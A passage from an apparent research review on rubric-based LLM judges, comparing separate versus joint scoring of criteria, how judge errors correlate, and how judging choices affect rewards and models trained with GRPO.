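Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge a weakness in that comparison. The separate run took place on 19 September 2026 and the joint run on 27 September, so the models or the computers running them could have changed in between. The last column of the table covers the same eight days without a change of mode. Subtracting it leaves about 6.9 points of change for Luna, 7.9 for Gemini and only 2.8 for DeepSeek. These figures are rough, with 529 verdicts per judge and no published intervals, but they suggest that most of DeepSeek's apparent mode effect came from the delay.

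Requests to DeepSeek went through OpenRouter, which distributes them among many hosting companies. The mix of hosts differed between the two dates. When Rao and Callison-Burch sent the same separate requests again, the reported number of prompt tokens matched the original on only 5 of 103 texts, which suggests that something had changed on the hosts' side.

Accuracy barely changed between modes because the differences went in both directions. On RiceChem, 11.8% of Luna's verdicts differed between modes, or about 97 of 819. Each verdict had only two possible answers, so exactly one mode was right in each disagreement. Joint scoring was 0.9 points less accurate overall, a difference of about seven verdicts, so separate scoring was right in about 52 of the disagreements (about 54%) and joint scoring in about 45.

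The choice of mode would therefore have mattered little with these judges for a benchmark that averages thousands of verdicts. But a developer who reads individual verdicts to find out what a response got wrong would see different answers depending on the mode, and would have little reason to trust one over the other.

### Do separate calls win by thinking more?

Separate scoring also gives the judge more computation, because these judges write new reasoning before answering each call. Across all the texts, Luna wrote about twice as much reasoning in separate scoring as in joint scoring, and Gemini and DeepSeek wrote about one and a half times as much. If separate scoring had been more accurate, the extra reasoning could have been the cause, and a joint call with a larger reasoning budget might have done equally well.

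Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the separate calls at a "high" effort setting, but did not run joint scoring with a larger budget. Gemini's reasoning tripled and Luna's grew by about 80%, yet no judge's overall accuracy across the nine panels changed by more than 0.5 points. Of the 27 comparisons between default and high effort, only one difference remained significant after correction for multiple testing, a 2.5-point gain for Gemini on ELLIPSE. DeepSeek's result is weaker evidence about the effect of extra reasoning, because its default effort was already close to high.

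Given these results, a bigger reasoning budget is unlikely to turn the near tie into a large advantage for joint scoring. Extra reasoning also doesn't explain Gemini's 6.1-point accuracy gain from joint scoring on the essays, since it wrote less reasoning in that mode. The effort tests give less evidence about judges that reason less than their default, as they do in joint scoring, because only DeepSeek repeated all the separate calls at a lower setting. It wrote about a fifth less reasoning, compared with a third less in joint scoring, and its accuracy fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance. No judge ran with reasoning turned off, so the choice of mode might matter more for cheaper judges that answer immediately.

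Stronger judges might too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a more expensive model from each company, but only in separate scoring.

### RAND's comparison with a single overall score

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five judges that answer without a reasoning phase. It compares five grading methods and concludes that the simplest works best, which sounds like an argument for putting the whole rubric in one call. Whether it is one depends on what each method sends to the judge:

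- "Single rubric" makes one call that contains the whole rubric and returns a single overall score.
- "List of items" makes one call per item, gets a score of 0 or 1 from each and adds them up. This is separate scoring.
- "Criteria decomposition" has a language model turn a general rubric into a tree of new criteria and subcriteria, then sets their weights by optimising them on synthetic examples. The report does not state whether the judge receives the new criteria together or one at a time.

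The report compares separate scoring with a single overall score on two biology benchmarks. None of its five methods clearly scores criteria jointly, so it cannot show whether criteria are better judged together or apart. BioTAQ has 48 questions with 1 to 22 items each, and biologists graded every answer. TwistDNA consists of logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and biologists graded the logs from 0 to 6. The table shows the average distance from the expert score as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

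| Judge | BioTAQ, overall score | BioTAQ, separate items | TwistDNA, overall score | TwistDNA, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |

On BioTAQ, separate scoring reduced errors for the three smaller models and increased them for the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. However, all five models did worse with separate scoring on TwistDNA, and the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap in all ten comparisons. The SARA experiments also conflict with this explanation, since their two 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint scoring. The evidence does not support a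 rule that small judges need separate calls.

Separate scoring also had smaller errors on BioTAQ questions with longer lists of items. Adding up more verdicts may explain part of this, because a wrongly awarded point can cancel a wrongly withheld one. Very few questions have long lists, though, with only one at each length from 17 items up.

Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying separate items for smaller models or long lists. That advice is reasonable for someone who needs only a total score, but it does not help a developer who needs a verdict on each criterion.

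Criteria decomposition had higher errors than the single rubric in all ten comparisons on the other two benchmarks, which cover school essays and harmful requests. The number of calls may not be the reason, because the method also changed the criteria. The original essay rubric refers to "examples, reasons, and other evidence", but the generated criteria require evidence from source texts, even though RAND told its human graders that the essays needed no outside source. The optimised weights gave structure and coherence 49% of the total, and grammar and vocabulary together 8%. The experts had also given each essay one overall score, so a judge that did the same had the easier task.

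Older work has the same limitation as evidence here. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, CheckEval (2025), a framework that replaces broad ratings with yes-or-no checklists, raised agreement. But replacing "rate the coherence from 1 to 5" with several specific questions changes what the judge has to decide, and this could help whether the questions are sent in one call or ten.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

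A fair test would use one prompt template and change only the number of criteria in its list, as the SARA team did. It would alternate separate and joint requests on the same day, sending them to a fixed model version on the same host. It would also run each mode at least twice, so that researchers could compare the differences between modes with the differences between runs of the same mode.

The test should include a joint condition with as much total reasoning as the separate calls use, because only that comparison can show whether isolation itself improves accuracy. Developers would still want to see the ordinary joint condition, since separate scoring comes with extra reasoning in practice.

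The labels need as much care as the prompts. Different people should label different criteria, as in Lai and colleagues' essay study, because a halo effect in the labels could make a judge with the same bias look more accurate. The labellers should follow the same instructions as the judge, and several people should label each criterion so that researchers can analyse disputed cases separately. The rubrics should be about as long as full HealthBench rubrics, instead of having two criteria per text as in Rao and Callison-Burch's HealthBench sample.

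Such a test would also need more texts. With 121 RiceChem answers, the 95% interval for Luna's difference ran from −3.4 to +1.7 points. Halving its width would take about four times as many answers, roughly 480, and would still leave a margin of more than one point either way.

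## Do separate calls make the judge's errors independent?

Separate calls make a judge's errors less dependent on one another, but not independent. Independent errors largely cancel in a rubric reward, while errors that rise and fall together do not. Two judges that are equally accurate on single criteria can therefore produce rewards of very different quality.

### How errors add up in the reward

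For a rubric of K equally weighted criteria, the judge's error on each criterion is +1 if it wrongly answers "met", −1 if it wrongly answers "not met" and 0 if it is right. The reward is the mean of the K verdicts, so its error is the mean of the K errors.

The variance of a sum equals the K separate variances plus the covariances of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. If every error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each covariance is ρσ². Dividing by K², because the reward is a mean, gives

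variance of the reward's error = [Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²] ÷ K² = (σ² ÷ K) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

A judge that is wrong on 15% of criteria, equally often in each direction, makes errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.15. With ten criteria and independent errors, the standard deviation of the reward's error is √0.015, or about 0.12. A correlation of 0.1 between the errors raises it to 0.17, and one of 0.3 raises it to 0.24. Each criterion is worth 0.1 of the reward, so the typical error grows from about one criterion's worth to more than two.

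| Number of criteria | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that adding informative criteria keeps reducing error when the criteria are uncorrelated. If their errors are correlated, the error variance of the average score cannot fall below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between errors and σ² is the error variance of a single criterion. At a correlation of 0.1, a rubric with unlimited criteria is no better than one with ten criteria whose errors are independent. At 0.3, doubling a rubric from ten criteria to twenty reduces the variance only slightly.

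Unequal weights also reduce the benefit of averaging. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the effective number of criteria, which is the number of equally weighted criteria that would average out independent noise equally well:

effective number = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

If nine criteria have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 10, the effective number is 19² ÷ 109, or about 3.3. Adding a common correlation to their formula gives

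variance of the reward's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ effective number]

With σ² = 0.15 and a correlation of 0.1, this lopsided rubric has a standard deviation of 0.24, the same as a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria with a correlation of 0.3.

Bhattarai and colleagues assume the noise on each criterion is independent and has mean zero, and they warn that systematic or correlated errors do not average out. Their judge scores the whole rubric in one call, which makes independence harder to assume.

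### Why averaging leaves a shared bias

Real judges' errors rarely average out to zero. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders in reinforcement learning, reports that rubric judges err mostly by accepting too much. Measured against a panel of frontier models, one weak judge had 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives on science rubrics, and 10.3% and 6.8% on medical rubrics.

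Suppose that the science figures are the error rates on unmet and met criteria respectively, and that a response meets half of its criteria. Its expected reward is then too high by

0.5 × 0.198 − 0.5 × 0.044 = 0.077

The excess is the same with ten criteria or a thousand. GRPO cancels it if every response in the group receives the same excess, but not if the judge is more lenient towards some responses than others. For example, a judge that favours long answers may raise several verdicts on a long response and none on a short one.

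Such response-specific leniency is one way errors become correlated across criteria. In the simplest model, each error is the sum of a part that all criteria of the response share and a part that is independent for each criterion. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part. Averaging removes the independent part but not the shared part, so the bottom row of the table does not fall to zero when errors are correlated.

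Joint scoring can add its own bias. Zhang and colleagues found that a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, answered "met" more often in joint scoring than in separate scoring at every position in the rubric, especially in the early and middle parts. The change was much smaller for the larger GPT-OSS-20B. For the small judge, separate calls therefore avoid some extra leniency that adding more criteria would not average out.

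### What separate calls remove

Separate calls stop an error in one explanation from influencing the next, since no call contains another call's output. Errors can still be correlated for other reasons. One is a gap in the judge's knowledge. If a response to the infection question confidently recommends the wrong drug and the judge can't recognize the mistake, it may wrongly accept the choice of drug, the dose and the explanation of why doctors prefer it, even in three separate calls. A fluent or very long response can have a similar effect without such a gap, because every call includes the whole response. Overlapping criteria add to the problem. If one criterion requires the correct dose and another requires a safe treatment plan, a single misreading of the dose can produce two errors.

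Separate calls guarantee independence only for the part of the error that changes from one run to the next, and that part can be small. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 score one criterion per call with reasoning turned off, and sent each request three times. On average across 12 combinations of dataset and response model, only 1.27% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same request, so this judge mostly repeats whatever mistakes it makes.

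Sunkavalli's essay study, in which every judge scored each Brazilian essay three times, also separates persistent disagreement between judges from random variation between calls. After allowing for each judge's general strictness, persistent disagreement about particular essays accounted for 14.3% of the variance in total scores. Variation between repeated calls accounted for 7.8%, and averaging more calls to the same judge reduces only this part.

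Joint scoring can also make errors negatively correlated. After scoring one criterion generously, a judge may score the next more strictly by contrast. In the FLASK example from *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, joint scoring moved two scores by one point in opposite directions, so the total stayed the same. With ten criteria and an error variance of 0.15, a correlation of −0.05 would reduce the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.09. The total would then be less noisy than with independent errors, even though the individual verdicts were no more accurate.

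### What researchers have measured so far

Sunkavalli's test with one call per competency comes closest to a direct measurement. In that test, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Using those values as ρ in the variance formula lowers the factor 1 + 4ρ from 2.24 to 1.64. If the variance on each competency stayed the same, the standard deviation of the noise in the total score would fall by about 14%, compared with 33% if the errors were fully independent.

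These halo values measure departures from the predictions of his statistical model, not from a correct score, so they are not strictly error correlations. The model estimates an essay's quality largely from the judges' own scores. If all the judges overrate an essay, the model overestimates its quality too, and the halo values don't include the shared error.

Raw correlations between verdicts are even less informative, since better responses tend to meet more criteria. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had an average correlation of about 0.60 across 210 attempts. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which uses rubrics to judge how relevant documents are to a search, found the same average in one of its tests. After its statistical model accounted for each document's overall relevance, the remaining correlations averaged 0.123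 in absolute value.

Yazdani and colleagues made a similar check on verdicts from separate calls, with 48 responses per prompt. They modeled the verdicts using a single quality level for each response, and a difficulty for each criterion along with a measure of how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. If the verdicts share no other influence, the parts the model doesn't explain should be uncorrelated apart from estimation error. Their average correlation was 0.045, compared with 0.061 for verdicts simulated to be independent, so the real verdicts showed no extra dependence on average.

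Criteria with similar wording were an exception. Among the most similar pairs, 18.5% had an unusually high remaining correlation, compared with 11.2% in the simulations. On the medical dataset, the figures were 23.5% and 11.6%. For pairs that shared almost no words, the rate was 3.7%, the same as in the simulations. Separate calls evidently do not stop a judge from giving correlated verdicts on overlapping criteria, although some of that correlation may be correct.

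A low remaining correlation does not rule out shared errors, however, because the model's estimate of quality can absorb them. Another experiment by Yazdani and colleagues suggests that this happens. They artificially changed some verdicts and tested how well their method recovered the original training signal, compared with counting the criteria met. When the false verdicts fell on a fixed 30% of the criteria, their method did better in all 19 settings, by 5.1 percentage points on average. When the changes made the judge lenient towards longer responses, it did worse in all 19, by 1.2 points. A model that relies on agreement between verdicts can discount an unreliable criterion, but it cannot detect an error that affects most criteria in the same direction.

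### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have used human labels to measure how a judge's errors on different criteria for the same response correlate under both separate and joint scoring. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) subtracts the distribution of human labels from each judge's answer and builds a matrix showing how closely the remainders match for each pair of judges. Researchers could adapt this method by keeping the judge fixed and comparing pairs of criteria instead.

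The calculation would run as follows:

1. Score the same responses in both modes, at least twice in each.
2. Subtract the human label from every verdict to get its error.
3. Subtract the average error on each criterion, and report that average separately as bias.
4. Correlate the errors on each pair of criteria across responses, which gives one matrix per mode.
5. Repeat step 4 with the two criteria taken from different runs, for example criterion 1 from the first run and criterion 2 from the second.

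Step 5 helps identify the cause of correlated errors. Errors from different runs can't influence each other through a shared text, so any correlation between them comes from lasting causes such as the judge's blind spots, the response and overlapping criteria. If joint scoring shows a higher correlation within runs than between them, the extra correlation came through the text the judge wrote. In separate scoring the two correlations should be equal, which gives a check on the method. Comparing correlations within and between runs would miss anchoring that happens the same way in every run, so comparing joint with separate scoring is still necessary.

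Many training rubrics are unique to one prompt, so their criteria do not recur often enough to fill a matrix. For these, researchers could divide the variance of each response's total error by the sum of the error variances on its criteria. If the rubrics are equal in length, this ratio directly estimates 1 + (K − 1)ρ.

A lenient judge's errors can be correlated even if its mistakes are independent once the correct verdicts are fixed. The judge can make a false "met" error only on an unmet criterion, so a poor response gives it more chances to err in the same direction. With the weak science judge's error rates, half of the criteria met, and a correlation of 0.6 between the correct verdicts, this effect alone would give the errors a correlation of about 0.08. Researchers should therefore also report error correlations separately for criteria that the response meets and criteria that it does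 not.

The human labels can distort the result too. In Sunkavalli's data, the human scores for the Brazilian essays had a remaining correlation of 0.48 between competencies, higher than 11 of the 12 judges had. This is another reason to have different people label different criteria.

A first estimate could use data Rao and Callison-Burch have already collected. Their 258 ELLIPSE essays all have the same six criteria, so they would fill a correlation matrix, with a standard error of about 0.06 on each correlation. The doubts about those essays' labels would also apply to this estimate.

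### Would different judges help?

Separate scoring lets a developer send each criterion to a different model. This would keep one model's peculiarities from causing errors across the criteria, but only if the other models do not make the same errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models often repeated classifiers' most confident errors, even when each criterion was scored in its own call. They took the 12 most confident errors that Jev, one of the cheap classifiers in their study, made on each of seven panels, and checked how the study's three language models had judged the same criteria. In separate scoring, 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors were independent, the expected share would be 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. In joint scoring, the share was 96.8%, compared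 with 50.7% expected. For a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the shares were 86.5% in separate scoring and 88.1% in joint scoring, with about 48% expected in each.

This shows that some errors persist across different companies' models and even across different types of model, so a new call to the same model is unlikely to remove them. It measures correlation between judges, not between criteria, so it does not show that a judge that is wrong on one criterion is more likely to be wrong on the next.

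The sample deliberately consists of extreme cases. Across all of Jev's errors, repeats exceeded the expected share by 19 to 34 percentage points on six panels and by 8.6 points on the seventh. Some "errors" may also be sound judgments that conflict with a doubtful label. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on panels with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

Studies of judge panels have found the same kind of dependence on other tasks. The variance formula applies to them with judges in place of criteria, so K judges are worth K ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent ones:

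| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.391 | 2.18 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.206 | 3.51 |

In the nine-judge study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In the ten-judge study, changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. Using different models still helped. Judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

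None of these studies gave different criteria to different judges, but Sunkavalli's variance figures suggest how much that could help at best. A judge's lasting disagreement about particular essays had a standard deviation of about 59 points on the 1,000-point scale. If that disagreement affected all five competencies equally, using a different judge for each would reduce the standard deviation to about 26 points, but it would not reduce errors that all five judges share.

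A developer who tries this should use the same judge for a given criterion on every response in a group. Constant differences in strictness between the models then cancel, but they become noise if the judge for a criterion changes from one response to the next. A weaker judge can also add more error than its independence removes. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median of several judges' verdicts on each criterion, the median was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

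## What does the choice do to the reward and to the trained model?

Zhang and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have trained the same models on the same data with both separate and joint scoring. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. They trained each model with GRPO on about 17,000 medical or 16,000 science questions, with eight responses per question. They ran all eight combinations of model, judge and subject in both scoring modes. The judge prompts for the two modes differed in more than the number of criteria.

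GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used in training, then graded each trained model on 500 held-out questions from the model's training dataset (RaR-Medicine or RaR-Science, both from Gunjal and colleagues). It also graded the medicine models on HealthBench and the science models on ResearchQA, both outside benchmarks.

### Groups that produce no training signal

A response group in which all eight rewards are equal produces no training signal, so the judge calls for that group are wasted.

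Zhang and colleagues measured the tie rate and the uniform rate. The tie rate is the share of response pairs in a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. For example, if six of a group's eight responses get 0.8 and the other two get 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 54%. The uniform rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are the same.

| Model and judge | Subject | Tied pairs, separate | Tied pairs, joint | Uniform groups, separate | Uniform groups, joint |
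|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | Medicine | 36.3% | 39.4% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | Science | 32.5% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | Medicine | 38.0% | 41.4% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | Science | 26.3% | 63.6% | 2.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | Medicine | 30.8% | 31.8% | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | Science | 32.8% | 32.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
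| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | Medicine | 34.8% | 35.9% | 6.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | Science | 28.9% | 35.9% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

Joint scoring produced more uniform groups in all eight settings, but the increase was large only when the weaker judge graded science answers. In the worst case, 33.8% of groups were uniform, and Qwen3-1.7B learned nothing from them. Joint scoring also produced more ties in the other groups. Overall, 63.6% of pairs were tied, including every pair in the uniform groups, so the average tie rate in the remaining 66.2% of groups must have been (63.6 − 33.8) ÷ 66.2, or 45%. The same calculation for separate scoring gives 24%.

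These figures come from one training seed and cover only the first 80 steps. The two modes also scored different responses, because each run scored responses from its own model as it trained. Some of the extra ties could therefore reflect what the model had learned by then.

A lenient judge is one likely cause of tied rewards. Suppose a rubric has seven equally weighted criteria and the judge independently accepts each with the same probability. Two responses then tie 21% of the time if that probability is 50%, 38% if it is 90% and 56% if it is 95%. Ties become more common as the judge becomes more lenient because more rewards are at or near the maximum. Unreadable replies from the judge could also cause ties. A 3-billion-parameter judge may garble a long structured reply, and responses would tie if the training program gave the same default reward to every response whose judgment it couldn't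 read.

### How joint scoring changed the verdicts

Zhang and colleagues also checked the judges' verdicts, using responses and judgments collected during training. They had GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 label each criterion and treated the majority label as correct. Joint scoring lowered the judge's accuracy in seven of the eight settings. The weaker judge became more lenient, giving credit more often both for criteria labelled as met and for those labelled as unmet. According to checks by GPT-OSS-120B, the weaker judge's explanations also supported its verdicts less often. The stronger judge changed much less.

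The researchers also had the judges repeat each verdict five times and compared all ten pairs of answers. Agreement was lower under joint scoring in seven of eight settings.

Joint scoring looks worse in these results than it did against human labels, where Rao and Callison-Burch found that joint and separate scoring nearly tied. Their judges were far more capable than a 3-billion-parameter model, which probably explains much of the difference. The labels may also explain some of it. If the three labelling models judged one criterion per call, they may have read each criterion the same way the separate judge did, which would bias their labels towards separate scoring.

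The weaker judge's extra leniency was greatest in the early and middle parts of the rubric. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested such position effects more directly by moving each criterion through every position in the list. Six open models scored stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, with all of a text's criteria in one call and no explanations. Position significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. On a five-point scale, the average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80.

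### Test scores after training

The table shows the joint-scoring result minus the separate-scoring result in percentage points, so a negative number means the model trained with joint scoring did worse. Gaps in bold are larger than the sum of the two modes' run-to-run standard deviations.

| Model and judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, weaker judge | +0.3 | **−2.7** | **−3.9** | +0.4 |
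| Qwen2.5-1.5B, stronger judge | −0.3 | **−1.0** | **−2.1** | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, weaker judge | −0.8 | +0.6 | **−1.1** | **−2.2** |
| Qwen3-1.7B, stronger judge | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Joint scoring had the higher mean in six of the 16 comparisons. If the modes were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The comparisons are not fully independent, because each trained model was evaluated on two tests.

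The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the count. Separate scoring led in all six gaps shown in bold, while joint scoring never led by more than 0.6 points. On average, joint scoring was 1.2 points behind with the weaker judge and 0.4 behind with the stronger one. For comparison, switching from the weaker to the stronger judge under separate scoring added 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.4 for Qwen3-1.7B.

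The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, scored one criterion per call in the same paper's experiments on choosing among finished answers. If it did so here too, it may have rewarded habits that models picked up from training with a judge that also scored one criterion per call.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a judge of the same size. Joint scoring scored higher on HealthBench (0.320 against 0.314) and ResearchQA (0.582 against 0.575) and lower on RaR-Medicine (0.513 against 0.533) and RaR-Science (0.574 against 0.577). Differences this small are not reliable, because each score comes from the best checkpoint and there is no measure of run-to-run spread.

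Ties do not explain the results well. The 2.7-point loss on RaR-Medicine is the largest gap relative to its run-to-run spread, yet joint scoring raised the uniform rate in that setting only from 7.3% to 8.3%. A different change to the judge shows more clearly that a high uniform rate does not reliably predict a worse model. When GPT-OSS-20B scored Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers one criterion at a time, the uniform rate was 38.8% without explanations and 6.2% when it explained each verdict first. Yet the trained model scored 0.262 on HealthBench and 0.323 on RaR-Medicine without explanations, and 0.261 and 0.321 with them. The scores come from several seeds, but the tie statistics come from only one, which may have been unusual.

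### Other training runs

Other studies compare rewards that differ in the number of calls, but they change too much else to isolate its effect.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to plan trips for groups of travellers. The method scores each plan separately for each traveller and combines the scores with weights fixed in advance. It reached 7.07 on a measure of how well plans served the group, compared with 6.50 for a single overall score, 6.31 for scores on five general qualities and 6.28 for a yes-or-no checklist. However, the gain could have come from any of the method's other features, since it also checks facts with software tools, tests some requirements with ordinary code and gives more weight to travellers who are harder to satisfy.

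*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) had a judge compare two stories at a time on one criterion, and rewarded each story by its share of wins within the group. Qwen3-4B trained this way beat its untrained version in 73.9% of comparisons on a fiction benchmark, versus 57.5% when trained with a whole-rubric reward. The whole-rubric judge returned a single overall score, not a verdict on each criterion. The per-criterion method also used pairwise comparisons and added a new criterion every 100 training steps, so the result is weak evidence about separate versus joint scoring.

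### Which errors survive the comparison within a group?

An error affects training only if it changes the differences in reward between responses in the same group. In the infection rubric, the drug has a weight of 5, the dose 3 and the bad advice −4. Suppose four responses all name the drug and none gives the bad advice, but only A and B state the dose.

| Judge's errors | Rewards for A, B, C, D | Training signals |
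|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 5/8, 5/8 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Rejects the drug in all four | 3/8, 3/8, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Accepts the missing dose in C and D | 1, 1, 1, 1 | none |
| Accepts the missing dose in C only | 1, 1, 1, 5/8 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |

Rejecting the drug four times is a serious grading error, but it cancels out. Accepting the missing dose in both C and D removes the signal, but accepting it only in C is worse because training then makes a response without a dose more likely.

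*MetaRubric* (2026) describes this last kind of error, in which a judge gives credit for a generic statement that lacks the specific information or action the criterion requires. The response can then earn as much reward as one that meets the criterion, or more. If this happens in many groups, the model learns to write generic statements.

A judge can apply the same lenient standard to every response and still do harm, since a verdict that is already "met" cannot rise any further. Leniency raises only the responses that fail the criterion, which brings them closer to those that meet it. For a positively weighted criterion, the expected reward difference between a response that meets it and one that doesn't is

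expected difference = (weight ÷ sum of positive weights) × (hit rate + rejection rate − 1)

where the hit rate is the share of met criteria that the judge accepts, and the rejection rate is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. With a hit rate of 0.85 and a rejection rate of 0.75, the last factor is 0.60. If leniency changes those rates to 0.95 and 0.45, the factor falls to 0.40, so a third of the difference disappears.

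Overall accuracy can hide this loss. If responses meet 80% of the criteria, the first judge is right 83% of the time and the more lenient one 85%, even though the lenient judge is worse at separating good responses from bad ones.

GRPO can partly make up for smaller differences. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number leaves the training signals unchanged. If leniency shrinks the expected differences on all criteria by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation scales them back up, along with any noise in the rewards.

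This correction fails when the factor varies between criteria, as it probably does for a judge whose leniency depends on position. The judge grades every response in a group against the same list, so the average effect of each position largely cancels. But a criterion in a lenient position produces a smaller expected difference between responses, as though its weight were lower. If the rubric lists the most important criteria first, the weaker judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiments would tend to underweight them.

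A developer who shuffles the criteria to counter position effects should use the same order for the whole response group. If each response gets a new order, a shift in scores that would have cancelled within the group becomes a random difference between rewards. The developer could instead score every response under several orders and average the results, but this requires more calls.

Many criteria have no effect on a given update. *RuACT* (2026) examined 122,768 pairs of prompts and criteria while Qwen3-4B trained on RaR-Medicine. In 35.7% of cases, every response in the group satisfied the criterion, and in another 25.2% none did. Only the remaining 39% affected the training signals. A judge's average accuracy over all criteria can therefore differ a lot from its accuracy on the criteria that affect an update. A judging error can also make an otherwise inactive criterion affect the update.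 For example, if all eight responses leave out the dose and the judge credits one of them, that response wrongly scores higher on that criterion than the other seven.

### When a difference between rewards is only noise

A tie rate shows how many responses the judge separated, but not whether it separated them correctly. Adding a random number to every reward would eliminate ties and uniform groups but provide no information about quality.

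GRPO can amplify a small random difference in a nearly tied group until it counts as much as a large real one. *Many Right Answers* gives the example of a group of eight in which seven rewards are equal and one is slightly higher. However small the gap, the higher response gets a signal of +2.47 and the others get −0.35, as if one response had fully succeeded and seven had failed. *RubricRM* (2026), which trains a judge of generated images, warns of the same amplification in groups with little spread. A tied group wastes judge calls, but if one wrong verdict breaks the tie, the model is trained in the wrong direction with a signal as large as a real difference would produce. A judge that turns ties into arbitrary differences may therefore do more damage than one that leaves them tied.

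Reward spread affects how fast a model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the reward barely varies across the model's likely responses, even if it ranks them perfectly. Their lower bound on training time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so the bound doubles when the variance falls eightfold. A less accurate reward with more spread can train a model faster. The proof covers direct maximisation of the expected reward, without GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. That division offsets small spread but cannot help when all rewards in a group are equal. The proof also does not imply that adding random spread would help, because accuracy still determines whether a higher reward means a better response.

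Zheng and colleagues calculated how often noise reverses a training signal. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as the variance of the true rewards within a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group's mean gets a signal with the correct sign with probability

Φ(√[signal-to-noise ratio ÷ (1 − 1/G)])

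where G is the number of responses and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the value in brackets. For groups of eight, the probability is 0.78 at a ratio of 0.5, 0.86 at a ratio of 1 and 0.98 at a ratio of 4.

This formula shows that correlated errors across criteria can make a correct sign less likely. Suppose the judge is wrong on 15% of ten criteria, as in the earlier example, and the true rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of a correct sign is then about 96% with independent errors, 90% with a correlation of 0.1 and 82% with a correlation of 0.3.

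Those figures are optimistic. Zheng and colleagues point out that many responses lie closer to the mean, where noise reverses the sign more easily, and that real judges have systematic biases, such as a preference for long answers. They also warn that errors correlated across responses to the same prompt reduce the signal-to-noise ratio. But correlation from an error that all responses share equally raises the ratio, because subtracting the group's mean removes the shared part. With a correlation of ρ between responses, the variance of the remaining error falls from σ²(1 − 1/G) to σ²(1 − ρ)(1 − 1/G). Correlation between criteria, by contrast, makes the reward noisier.

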